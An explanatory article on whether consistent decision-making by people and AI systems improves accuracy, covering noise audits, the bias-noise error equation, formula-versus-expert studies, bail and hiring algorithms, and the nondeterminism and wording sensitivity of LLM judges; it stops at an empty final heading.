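# Is perfect decision consistency a virtue or a vulnerability for deployed AI?

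## What does it mean for a decision-maker to be consistent?

A person, organisation or machine is consistent to the degree that it treats like cases alike. Most research on consistency concerns people, such as judges who pass sentence, doctors who read X-rays and insurers who set prices. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because banks, employers and public agencies hand such decisions to software, and one program can apply the same rule to millions of cases. Supporters expect this consistency to bring fewer errors and fairer treatment. Critics reply that a rule that never varies repeats any error it contains and is easier for people to exploit.

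Suppose an insurance company sends the same client's file to six underwriters, the employees who set the price of a policy. Working alone, they quote $14,000, $17,000, $21,000, $24,000, $26,000 and $30,000. Suppose also that the client's true risk justifies a premium of $20,000. What the client pays then depends on which underwriter gets the file. Organisations do run this exercise, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls a noise audit in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements of the same case. At one insurer, executives expected a variability of about 10 per cent, but the real figure was about 55 per cent.

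### Repeatability, stability and uniformity

The everyday word "inconsistent" fits the six underwriters, but it covers several properties. *Repeatability* means that the same system gives the same answer when shown the same case again. An underwriter who prices the file at $24,000 in March and, having forgotten it, at $24,000 in June is repeatable. The term has strict conditions in metrology, the science of measurement. The *repeatability condition of measurement* in the JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology requires the same procedure, operators, instrument and location, with only a short time between measurements.

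*Stability* means that irrelevant changes to a case, such as its wording, do not change the answer. For example, the quote stays at $24,000 when a clerk retypes the file with its paragraphs in another order. *Uniformity* means that different offices or institutions decide the same case the same way, which the six underwriters fail to do. The nearest idea in measurement is reproducibility, which AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines by a change of place and operator.

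A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce an answer piece by piece from predicted probabilities, provide clear examples. Developers often use an LLM as a judge, showing it two answers to a question and asking which is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were repeatable but not stable. Both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but their choices depended on the order of the two answers. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer about half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini's was 12.5 points away.

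A judge that gives repeatable verdicts may still disagree with other judges. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an LLM judge's agreement with its own reruns averaged 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between different judge models was only 0.435 to 0.549. Self-agreement limits agreement between models, since a judge that sometimes disagrees with itself cannot agree perfectly with another. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for sensitivity to wording, also takes self-agreement into account. It compares a judge's verdicts on reworded requests with that judge's agreement with itself on unchanged ones, because ordinary run-to-run variation would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

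Whether a decision-maker is stable also depends on which factors count as irrelevant, and people disagree about that. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which responded to precedent. Someone who thinks sympathy has no place in an appeal will call the model more stable. Posner is less sure. Law students behaved like the model, and he asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

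Accuracy, or closeness to the right answer, is separate from all of these properties. If all six underwriters quoted $30,000, their quotes would be perfectly uniform and $10,000 too high. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain the difference with teams of shooters at an arcade. One team's shots land in a tight cluster well away from the bull's-eye, while another's scatter all around it. Someone who looks only at the back of the target can see which team scatters, but not whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye. Consistency is therefore easy to audit, because nobody needs to know the right answer, but a system can pass that audit and still be wrong every time.

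### The error equation

*Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives a formula for how much consistency is worth to someone who wants accurate decisions. The book defines bias as average error in one direction. The six quotes average $22,000, so their bias is $2,000 upwards. According to Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), the book treats the error in any single judgement as this bias plus a remainder. The highest quote is $10,000 too high, of which $2,000 is bias and $8,000 is remainder.

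The usual measure of overall error is the mean squared error: square each miss, then average the squares. Squaring keeps a miss on one side from cancelling a miss on the other. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the example of two felons who receive three and seven years when both should receive five. The average sentence is right and both sentences are wrong. With noise measured as the standard deviation, the typical distance of the judgements from their own average, the formula is

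mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Squaring "bias plus remainder" gives bias², remainder² and a cross term, which averages to zero because the remainders do. The six quotes miss the true value by −6, −3, 1, 4, 6 and 10, and the squares of these errors average 33. The quotes differ from their own mean by −8, −5, −1, 2, 4 and 8, and the squares of these differences average 29. Adding the squared bias, 4, to 29 also gives 33.

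So a cut in squared noise lowers the total exactly as much as an equal cut in squared bias, and in the example noise is by far the larger share. However, the equation needs a true value. Hai-Jew notes that, by the book's own admission, the equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, where a true value is hard to define. A claims record can eventually show what a client's risk was worth, but no such record exists for the proper punishment of a burglary. In such cases an auditor can still measure the scatter, but not how removing it affects accuracy.

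To find out where the scatter comes from, the company must have every underwriter price many files, and some of them twice. Differences between the underwriters' overall averages are *level noise*, which arises because some underwriters are harsher than others. Differences between one person's two answers to the same file are *occasion noise*, the effect of a bad night or a rushed afternoon. The rest is *stable pattern noise*, which comes from each underwriter's lasting quirks. Sibony and Sunstein, in a summary of *Noise*, give the example of a judge who is tough in general but less so about certain offences, and a lenient colleague who is tougher when the offender has a record. They report that stable pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, uses slightly different terms, splitting noise²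 into level noise² and pattern noise² and counting occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

Suppose the company's audit finds level noise of 3, stable pattern noise of 4 and occasion noise of 2, again in thousands of dollars. With a bias of 2, the mean squared error is 4 + 9 + 16 + 4 = 33. Now the company picks one underwriter at random and builds a model that copies that person's judgments without the occasion noise. The model is repeatable, and since every office uses it, the company's decisions are uniform. A noise audit would find no noise, but the expected error would fall only from 33 to 29, because the model removes only the occasion noise.

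| Who sets the price | Expected mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| One underwriter, chosen at random | 4 + 9 + 16 + 4 = 33 | about $5,700 |
| A perfect copy of one underwriter, chosen at random | 4 + 9 + 16 = 29 | about $5,400 |
| The average of two underwriters | 4 + 29/2 = 18.5 | about $4,300 |
| The average of ten underwriters | 4 + 29/10 = 6.9 | about $2,600 |
| The average of very many underwriters | approaches 4 | $2,000 |

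The 29 is also an average over everyone the company might copy, and the company will copy only one person. Suppose half the underwriters price 3 above the group's average and half price 3 below. A copy of a high pricer has a bias of 5 and an error of 25 + 16 = 41, which is worse than the noisy department it replaced. A copy of a low pricer has a bias of −1 and an error of 17. Level and pattern errors that used to vary between underwriters are now the same at every desk. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, defines terms to match, using "noise" only for occasion noise and counting any error that stays with a judge as bias.

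If the underwriters' errors are independent of one another, averaging *k* of their judgments keeps the bias but divides the squared noise by *k*, so averaging two judgments halves it. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment in which people estimated a figure whose correct value was $69. One person's guess missed by $45 on average, the mean of two people's guesses by $35, and the mean of three by $30. The gain depends heavily on independence, because averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share.

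Repeatability alone therefore removes 4 of the 33 units of error in the example, while averaging can remove up to 29. Other numbers would change the proportions, and where occasion noise dominates, a faithful copy of one person does well. But the example separates repeatability from averaging, which the phrase "replace people with an algorithm" tends to merge. A model trained with least squares, a common method, on the whole department's past quotes estimates the average quote for each kind of file. Most of its advantage over a single underwriter comes from this averaging and would remain even if its quotes varied slightly from day to day, though the model would also keep its bias of 2.

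### Scores, thresholds and policies

Many decisions end in yes or no instead of a price. A *classifier* is a rule that takes the facts of a case and returns a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". To train one, a lender gives a learning algorithm past loans with known outcomes, and the algorithm searches for a rule that would have sorted them well. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that such a rule usually combines a *score* with a *threshold*. The score is a single number that summarises the case, such as an estimated 83 per cent chance of repayment. The threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a decision.

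The right threshold for approving a loan depends on the costs of the two mistakes, lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose a default costs the lender $8,000 and a good loan earns $2,000. At a repayment probability *p*, the lender's expected gain is 2,000*p* and its expected loss is 8,000(1 − *p*), so lending is profitable on average only when *p* exceeds 0.8. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be one half. Setting the threshold therefore means choosing which errors to tolerate, and two banks that give an applicant the same score can still decide differently.

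A small change in a score can alter a decision only when the score is near the threshold. If scores drift by a hundredth, an applicant at 0.95 keeps the loan, but one at 0.80 may lose it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a model called Jev five times over the same graded answers, asking for the probability that each answer met a criterion. On one set of answers, about 3 per cent of the verdicts changed at least once, all of them where the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off.

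A *deterministic policy* maps each input to exactly one decision. A *randomised policy* gives each input a known probability of each decision and draws the decision from those probabilities. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes a simple way to build a randomised policy by drawing the threshold from a chosen distribution. If the bank picks a threshold uniformly at random between 0.75 and 0.85 for each applicant, someone who scores 0.90 always gets the loan, someone who scores 0.70 never does, and someone who scores 0.80 has an even chance. Two applicants who score 0.80 may get different decisions, but they had the same odds. A deterministic threshold is the special case in which the draw always gives the same number.

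Deliberate chance of this sort differs from unintended variation. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls a process stochastic when probability theory can describe its outcomes, and points out that software and hardware can add variation that the theory cannot describe. LLMs are prone to both kinds of variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the same pair. Turning off the models' deliberate randomness reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

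This qualifies a common claim in the literature on noise. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) writes that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment, though they may also encode discrimination. The first part is true of a classifier with a fixed score and threshold. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony adds the condition that the machine gives the same judgements "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". Commercial models do change. After putting more than 800,000 queries to LLMs, Carissa Chen warned that the same commercial model might answer the same question differently within a few months (Harvard Law School, *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges*).

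A bank that keeps its classifier and threshold fixed gets repeatability and, across its branches, uniformity. This raises three worries, and only evidence can show how serious each one is. If the score is wrong about some kind of applicant, the bank makes that mistake with every such applicant, and no colleague is there to decide differently. Applicants can learn what affects the score and improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. And if rival banks buy the same model and set similar thresholds, a person refused by one may be refused by all of them.

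## How much do decisions improve when noise is removed?

Two findings support accepting those risks. People's judgements vary far more than their employers suppose, and crude rules that never vary have matched or beaten trained experts in most comparisons since the 1950s. But a formula can beat a person by being consistent or by weighting the facts better, and these two gains can differ a lot in size.

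### What noise audits find

Kahneman's interest in noise began at the insurance company. About 50 underwriters there put dollar values on realistic, routine cases of insuring financial firms against fraud, as he recalls in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The gap between two underwriters is the difference between their premiums divided by the average of the two. The median gap between randomly chosen pairs was 55 per cent, as with quotes of $14,500 and $25,500. For the six imaginary underwriters, it is 34 per cent. Claims adjusters, who decide how much the insurer pays out, differed by a median of 43 per cent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The insurer's executives had expected about 10 per cent, which was also the median answer from 828 senior executives in various industries.

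These figures measure disagreement rather than error, but they imply a minimum error. If two quotes for the same file differ by $11,000, at least one of them is off by $5,500 or more, whatever the right price is. One senior executive guessed that the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both the clients who left because of high quotes and the losses on policies sold too cheaply. The audit did not test that guess.

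In 1981 researchers asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the same 16 hypothetical criminal cases. Sibony and Sunstein report that the average sentence was seven years and that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. *Noise* attributes the variation equally to level noise and pattern noise, at 2.4 years each. Their squares add, so the total is about 3.4 years. Each judge saw each case only once, so the pattern noise includes any occasion noise.

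In 1984, Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which created a commission to set sentencing ranges that judges had to follow. Variation in sentences dropped significantly. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business. Crime and prosecution also changed over those two decades, but it is hard to explain without the guidelines why variation fell when they became mandatory and rose when they became advisory.

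Criminal sentences have no true value to check against, so the defence of uniformity rests on equal treatment rather than accuracy. Courts and underwriting departments are supposed to speak with "one voice", as The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* puts it, so that a sentence depends on the crime and not on which judge hears the case. This argument would hold even if uniform sentences were no more accurate on average.

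### Why simple formulas beat experts

Researchers can measure accuracy directly when outcomes are known. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between experts' judgments and predictions calculated by formula from the facts of a case. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies.

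Meehl's comparison cannot show why the formulas did better, because they never varied and statisticians had also fitted their weights to real outcomes. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found a way to separate these two advantages. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and rated whether each patient was more likely psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of the test scores) to the psychologist's ratings, not to the patients' true diagnoses, so the model contained no medical knowledge that the psychologist lacked. Most of the models predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologists they copied.

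In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared these results with those of other formulas for the same patients. The figures are correlations with the true diagnosis, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The average psychologist | 0.28 |
| A linear model with random weights | 0.30 |
| The average linear model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
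| A linear model with equal weights | 0.34 |
| A linear model fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Replacing the psychologist with a copy that applies the psychologist's weights consistently raises the correlation by 0.03. Giving the copy the best weights adds another 0.15, so consistency accounts for about a sixth of the total improvement in this dataset.

Even the 0.03 is not pure repeatability. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, in a 2008 meta-analysis of 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles, worked with an equation that shows what such a model removes:

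accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + the value of non-linear insight.

Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it measures whether the judge gives weight to the right things. Replacing the judge with a linear model sets Rₛ to 1 and removes the last term, leaving G × Rₑ. For Goldberg's patients, Rₑ was 0.46 and the average model scored 0.31, so G was about 0.67. The model is more accurate than the judge whenever the judge loses more accuracy by departing from a linear rule than the judge's subtler insights add. The model was usually more accurate in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected.

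But Rₛ falls below 1 both because of occasion noise and because a psychologist may consistently apply a private rule, such as ignoring one score whenever another is high. A linear model discards both. Only repeated ratings of the same profiles can separate them. If a psychologist's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the standard correction implies that removing the occasion noise alone would raise an accuracy of 0.28 to 0.28/√0.8, or about 0.31. If they correlate at 0.95, accuracy would rise only to about 0.29.

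Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel (2020) tested an extreme version of the idea on three samples of candidates for management jobs, 847 people in all. Experts had scored each candidate on seven qualities and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with 10,000 linear models that had random weights, each of which applied the same weights to every candidate. In two of the samples, every random model predicted job performance better than the experts did. In the third, 77 per cent did.

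People who score well on one quality tend to score well on the others, so it hardly matters how a formula weights them. If two ratings correlate at 0.5, a formula that counts one three times as heavily as the other still produces scores that correlate at 0.96 with a plain sum. An expert who changes the weights from one candidate to the next gains little when the change is right and adds noise when it is wrong.

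Weighting mattered much more in Goldberg's data because the test scores pointed in different directions. His best-known rule for the test adds three of the scales and subtracts two others. An organisation can't learn which scales to subtract just by being consistent. Even Dawes's models, which used random weights, had the correct signs. So an organisation whose measures all point the same way can expect much of its gain to come from applying almost any sensible rule consistently, while one with conflicting evidence needs outcome data and someone to fit the weights.

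### Bail

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, so it is a good test of machine prediction. But nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done outside, so researchers cannot directly check whether an algorithm is right to recommend releasing that person.

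In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences among judges to work around the lack of data on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Their main data covered about 758,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Courts there assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, the researchers start with the lenient judges' 90, whose later conduct is on record, and have the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail. They can then compare the conduct of the remaining 80 with that of the 80 the strict judges released.

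In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to weigh. Violent crime also fell, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These results are all simulated, and no court released anyone based on the algorithm's predictions. Judges may also care about things it did not predict.

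Part of this gain comes from removing noise. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own release decisions, which is Goldberg's method on a far larger scale, and that model also did better than the judges. But an algorithm trained on what defendants did can also correct systematic errors, which a model of a judge would copy and a noise audit of that judge would not reveal. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*.

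The commercial tool COMPAS, which courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, is a counterexample. It is consistent and draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables, yet *Psychological AI* reports that it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The same article describes a much simpler way to predict missed court dates, which selects a few features, fits their weights and then rounds them, deliberately giving up precision to improve prediction.

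### Hiring tests and AI interviewers

The machine's advantage in bail decisions was found in simulation, but the evidence on hiring comes from firms that changed how they decide. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green (high potential), yellow and red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a major problem for these firms, where the median worker stayed 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 15 per cent.

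Managers kept overruling the hiring test. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant rated yellow while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only because they spotted something the test missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Higher output did not make up for the shorter stays, since in the firms that recorded output per hour, more exceptions did not go with higher productivity.

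The paper acknowledges that its data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who overruled the test. The finding is also about managers as a group, and some individual exceptions were surely good ones. Still, it undermines the common belief that discretion does more good than harm, at least in jobs as uniform as these. It does not show whether the managers who overruled the test were noisy or had steady prejudices, because either would lead to their hires leaving sooner.

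A more recent experiment changed an earlier step, the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent that identified itself as AI, or whichever of the two the applicant preferred. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that the company received 70,884 applications and that the main comparison, between the human and AI groups, covers 53,660 of them.

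Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73 per cent received offers, against 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by humans, a rise of 12 per cent. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month, mostly because more of them received offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to be there a month later. These smaller differences are more informative, because if recruiters had simply lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been weaker and the proportions who started and stayed should have fallen.

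In a 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI interviewer's benefit to "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters' but still responded to the individual applicant. When recruiters each collect information in their own way, some of the information used in the decision reflects the interviewer rather than the applicant. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised who conducted the interview, not how consistent it was. The evidence linking the gain to consistency comes from the transcripts, where the difference is modest on at least one measure, with 42 per cent of the AI's interviews being comprehensive against 39 per cent of the humans'. Recruiters also gave higher scores to the AI's interviewees than to people they had interviewed themselves, and relied more on the language test when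 deciding about them. Any of these differences could account for some of the gain.

Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent of interviews had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones. But the share of surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination fell from 5.98 to 3.30 per cent, and 78 per cent of applicants who had a choice picked the AI. The study's design was registered in advance, and the paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

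### What counts as the same case?

All of this assumes that someone can tell when two cases are alike. Vasant Dhar, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, expects noise audits to be much harder in justice than in insurance, because it is easier to establish that two insurance applications are the same than that two crimes are. This is less of a problem than it seems for a formal audit, because every judge reads the same file and nobody has to match real crimes. The bail study instead compares large groups of defendants who are alike on average because of near-random assignment. But the difficulty returns when someone prepares the audit file and decides which facts the judges can consider. Judges then can't take into account anything they would have noticed only in the courtroom.

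Legal reviews of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* have been mixed. Barry (2021), in *Noise Pollution*, welcomes the book and passes on its advice for limiting the damage noise does. The most developed legal criticism, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in the Michigan Law Review, accuses the three of treating AI as a "silver bullet". It also objects that defining noise as *unwanted* variation lets them avoid saying who decides what is wanted. If some judges are lenient and others average, it questions why the lenient ones are the noisy ones. Strictly, neither group is noisy, because level noise is the spread between them. But the question matters once a single rule replaces both groups, because the rule must adopt somebody's level of severity.

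The review also argues that a trained model can learn the noise in human decisions. A written rule such as "hire anyone who completed high school" has no noise. A trained model derives its rule from past decisions, which are full of noise, and if it fits them too closely, it learns their quirks along with the pattern. A model trained on the decisions of the harshest judges, for example, will treat everyone as severely as they did. Such a model could be called noisy because it reproduces unwanted variation, or noiseless because it gives the same answer each time. In the second sense, it has reduced noise by increasing bias.

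According to the review, this contradicts the book's claim that bias and noise contribute to error independently. That goes too far, because the error equation is arithmetic and holds whatever produced the bias and noise. But the criticism does weaken the advice that people draw from the equation. Reducing noise brings its full benefit only if bias stays the same, and copying a single high pricer raised bias.

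The closing chapters of *Noise* take up seven objections to noise reduction, from its expense to the loss of individual discretion, and conclude that it "remains a worthy and even an urgent goal". When a rule is crude or prejudiced, the book recommends writing a better rule rather than returning to inconsistent judgments. It also argues that people should in principle be able to design an algorithm that ignores race and gender. The Michigan review doubts this, since a model can pick up the same information from other features of the case. The bail study offers some support for the book's view, because its simulated gains did not require wider racial gaps. However, it is one simulation in one city, and its designers checked for the problem.

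The book also doesn't recommend handing every decision to machines. Much of its practical advice, which it calls decision hygiene, is to collect independent judgements and average them, give judges a shared scale, and break complex judgements into parts. An organisation can do all of that with people and without settling on one person's view. Dhar complains that the book is too timid about algorithms. It says they are not a universal substitute for human judgement, and he replies that nobody needs a universal substitute. The useful question is which cases a machine should pass to a person, and he concedes that unusual cases are hard to recognise while they are happening.

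The Michigan review concedes that consistency may have one legal advantage. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who sued the retailer for discrimination failed to win class-action status partly because they could not show a "common direction" in thousands of managers' separate decisions on pay and promotion. If a single model had made those decisions, they would have had a common direction that a court could examine.

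## Are AI systems more consistent than people, and does that make them better judges?

A court could examine a model's "common direction" only if the model decides the same way across days, wordings and offices. A fixed formula does this by design. An LLM may not, and people now use LLMs for tasks such as interpreting contracts and grading written answers. Judges use them too. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner cited surveys in which a majority of federal judges said they used AI tools in some capacity.

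### Asking the same question twice

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The draw is known as sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the leading token. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

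pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "yes" 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.5, 88 per cent of the time. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing at random, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which its engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's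 birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token depends on the text before it, so one small difference leads to others.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An LLM's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions.

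The answer an AI system gives one person can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server processes several users' requests together, in groups whose size depends on how busy the service is, and its software splits up the sums differently for large groups and small ones. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines found that this is the main cause of the inconsistency. Engineers often blame the graphics chips instead, because their many processors work in parallel and may finish in any order, but a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

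The company's repair makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. With the repair, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the repair and 42 seconds after some improvement. An organisation that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers with perhaps 60 per cent more computing time, as long as it also keeps its hardware and software versions fixed. Customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to do this.

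Rounding matters less for a one-word verdict than for a long biography, because a shorter output has fewer near-ties that rounding can tip. In Yagubyan's repeated tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero raised a model's agreement with its own majority verdict from about 86 to about 95 per cent. Nearly all the variation came from 15 of the 29 pairs of answers, where 24 per cent of verdicts went against the majority, compared with fewer than 3 per cent on the other 14. OpenAI has since superseded both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The pairs were also closely matched, so ordinary work should produce less variation.

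Some uses may produce more inconsistency. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the scores LLM judges gave the same text on different runs were, in the worst case, almost arbitrary. *JudgeSense* compared calling a judge directly with running it inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. The judge agreed with itself much less inside the harness, which matters because companies increasingly run models as agents.

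Another way to steady a verdict is to ask many times and take the majority. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough to reproduce the verdict of 50 runs 95 per cent of the time on average, although even 50 were too few for the closest pairs. Voting takes more runs than setting the temperature to zero, but it also shows the operator how close a case was, which a system that always returns the same answer does not. A split of 26 to 24, for example, is a sign that the case was nearly even and that a person should look at it.

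### Changing the wording

Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked several LLMs for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurer to cover a lawsuit over it. Newsom found the answers helpful, though the outcome did not depend on them. Lawyers who dislike using LLMs this way have since asked whether the answers would change if the question were worded differently.

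The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested AI consistency with 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that the answers depended considerably on the phrasing. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), who describe Choi's work in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 14 open models and GPT-4 about 138 insurance scenarios, wording each question in nine ways. Some of the changes were trivial, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", yet slight changes of format could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who had judged the same scenarios. Stein et al. (2026), who oppose the use of LLMs in judges' chambers, call the experimental results of those who favor it "brittle and frequently arbitrary".

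Some of the nine wordings were not trivial changes, however. One asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was *not* covered, which would confuse plenty of people. The human participants answered only a plain version, so the study can't show whether people would have been more consistent. *JudgeSense* also had a problem with wording. Its first version was withdrawn partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

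The rebuilt benchmark is more careful and tests 25 judges on 880 items. After allowing for each judge's ordinary variation, it found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but by enough to matter in practice on only two. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, at about three times the size of the effect on the next task. Someone who wants stable answers from an LLM should therefore ask it to choose between options if the decision allows.

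Spelling mistakes can also change a verdict, and they do so more in one direction than the other. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked four LLM judges whether each of 3,822 short passages picked out one of two people or neither. Each passage was written in reply to a question that invited a stereotype, such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. The researchers then added typos, used informal spelling or removed punctuation, and asked again. With a realistic level of errors, GPT-5.4 changed about 2 per cent of its verdicts, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changed up to 12 per cent.

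Verdicts moved from "neither" to one of the two people far more often than they moved back, by a factor of up to 120. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to recognise that it is neutral, whereas a single surviving phrase can be enough to suggest a stereotype. Whatever the reason, a company that used a fragile judge to measure prejudice in its users' posts would overestimate it, especially among people who write informally. Collecting more posts would not help, because errors that look random in single posts add up to a bias across thousands. The bias and noise terms in the error equation therefore do not correspond neatly to steady and unsteady systems.

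Newer models tend to be more stable, but a model that is stable under one kind of irrelevant change may not be stable under another. Typos barely affected GPT-5.4. But when Norman and colleagues tested the effect of answer order, its rate of choosing the first answer was 8 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. *JudgeSense* found that, within a single family of models, larger models were not predictably more stable than smaller ones.

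### Changing the model

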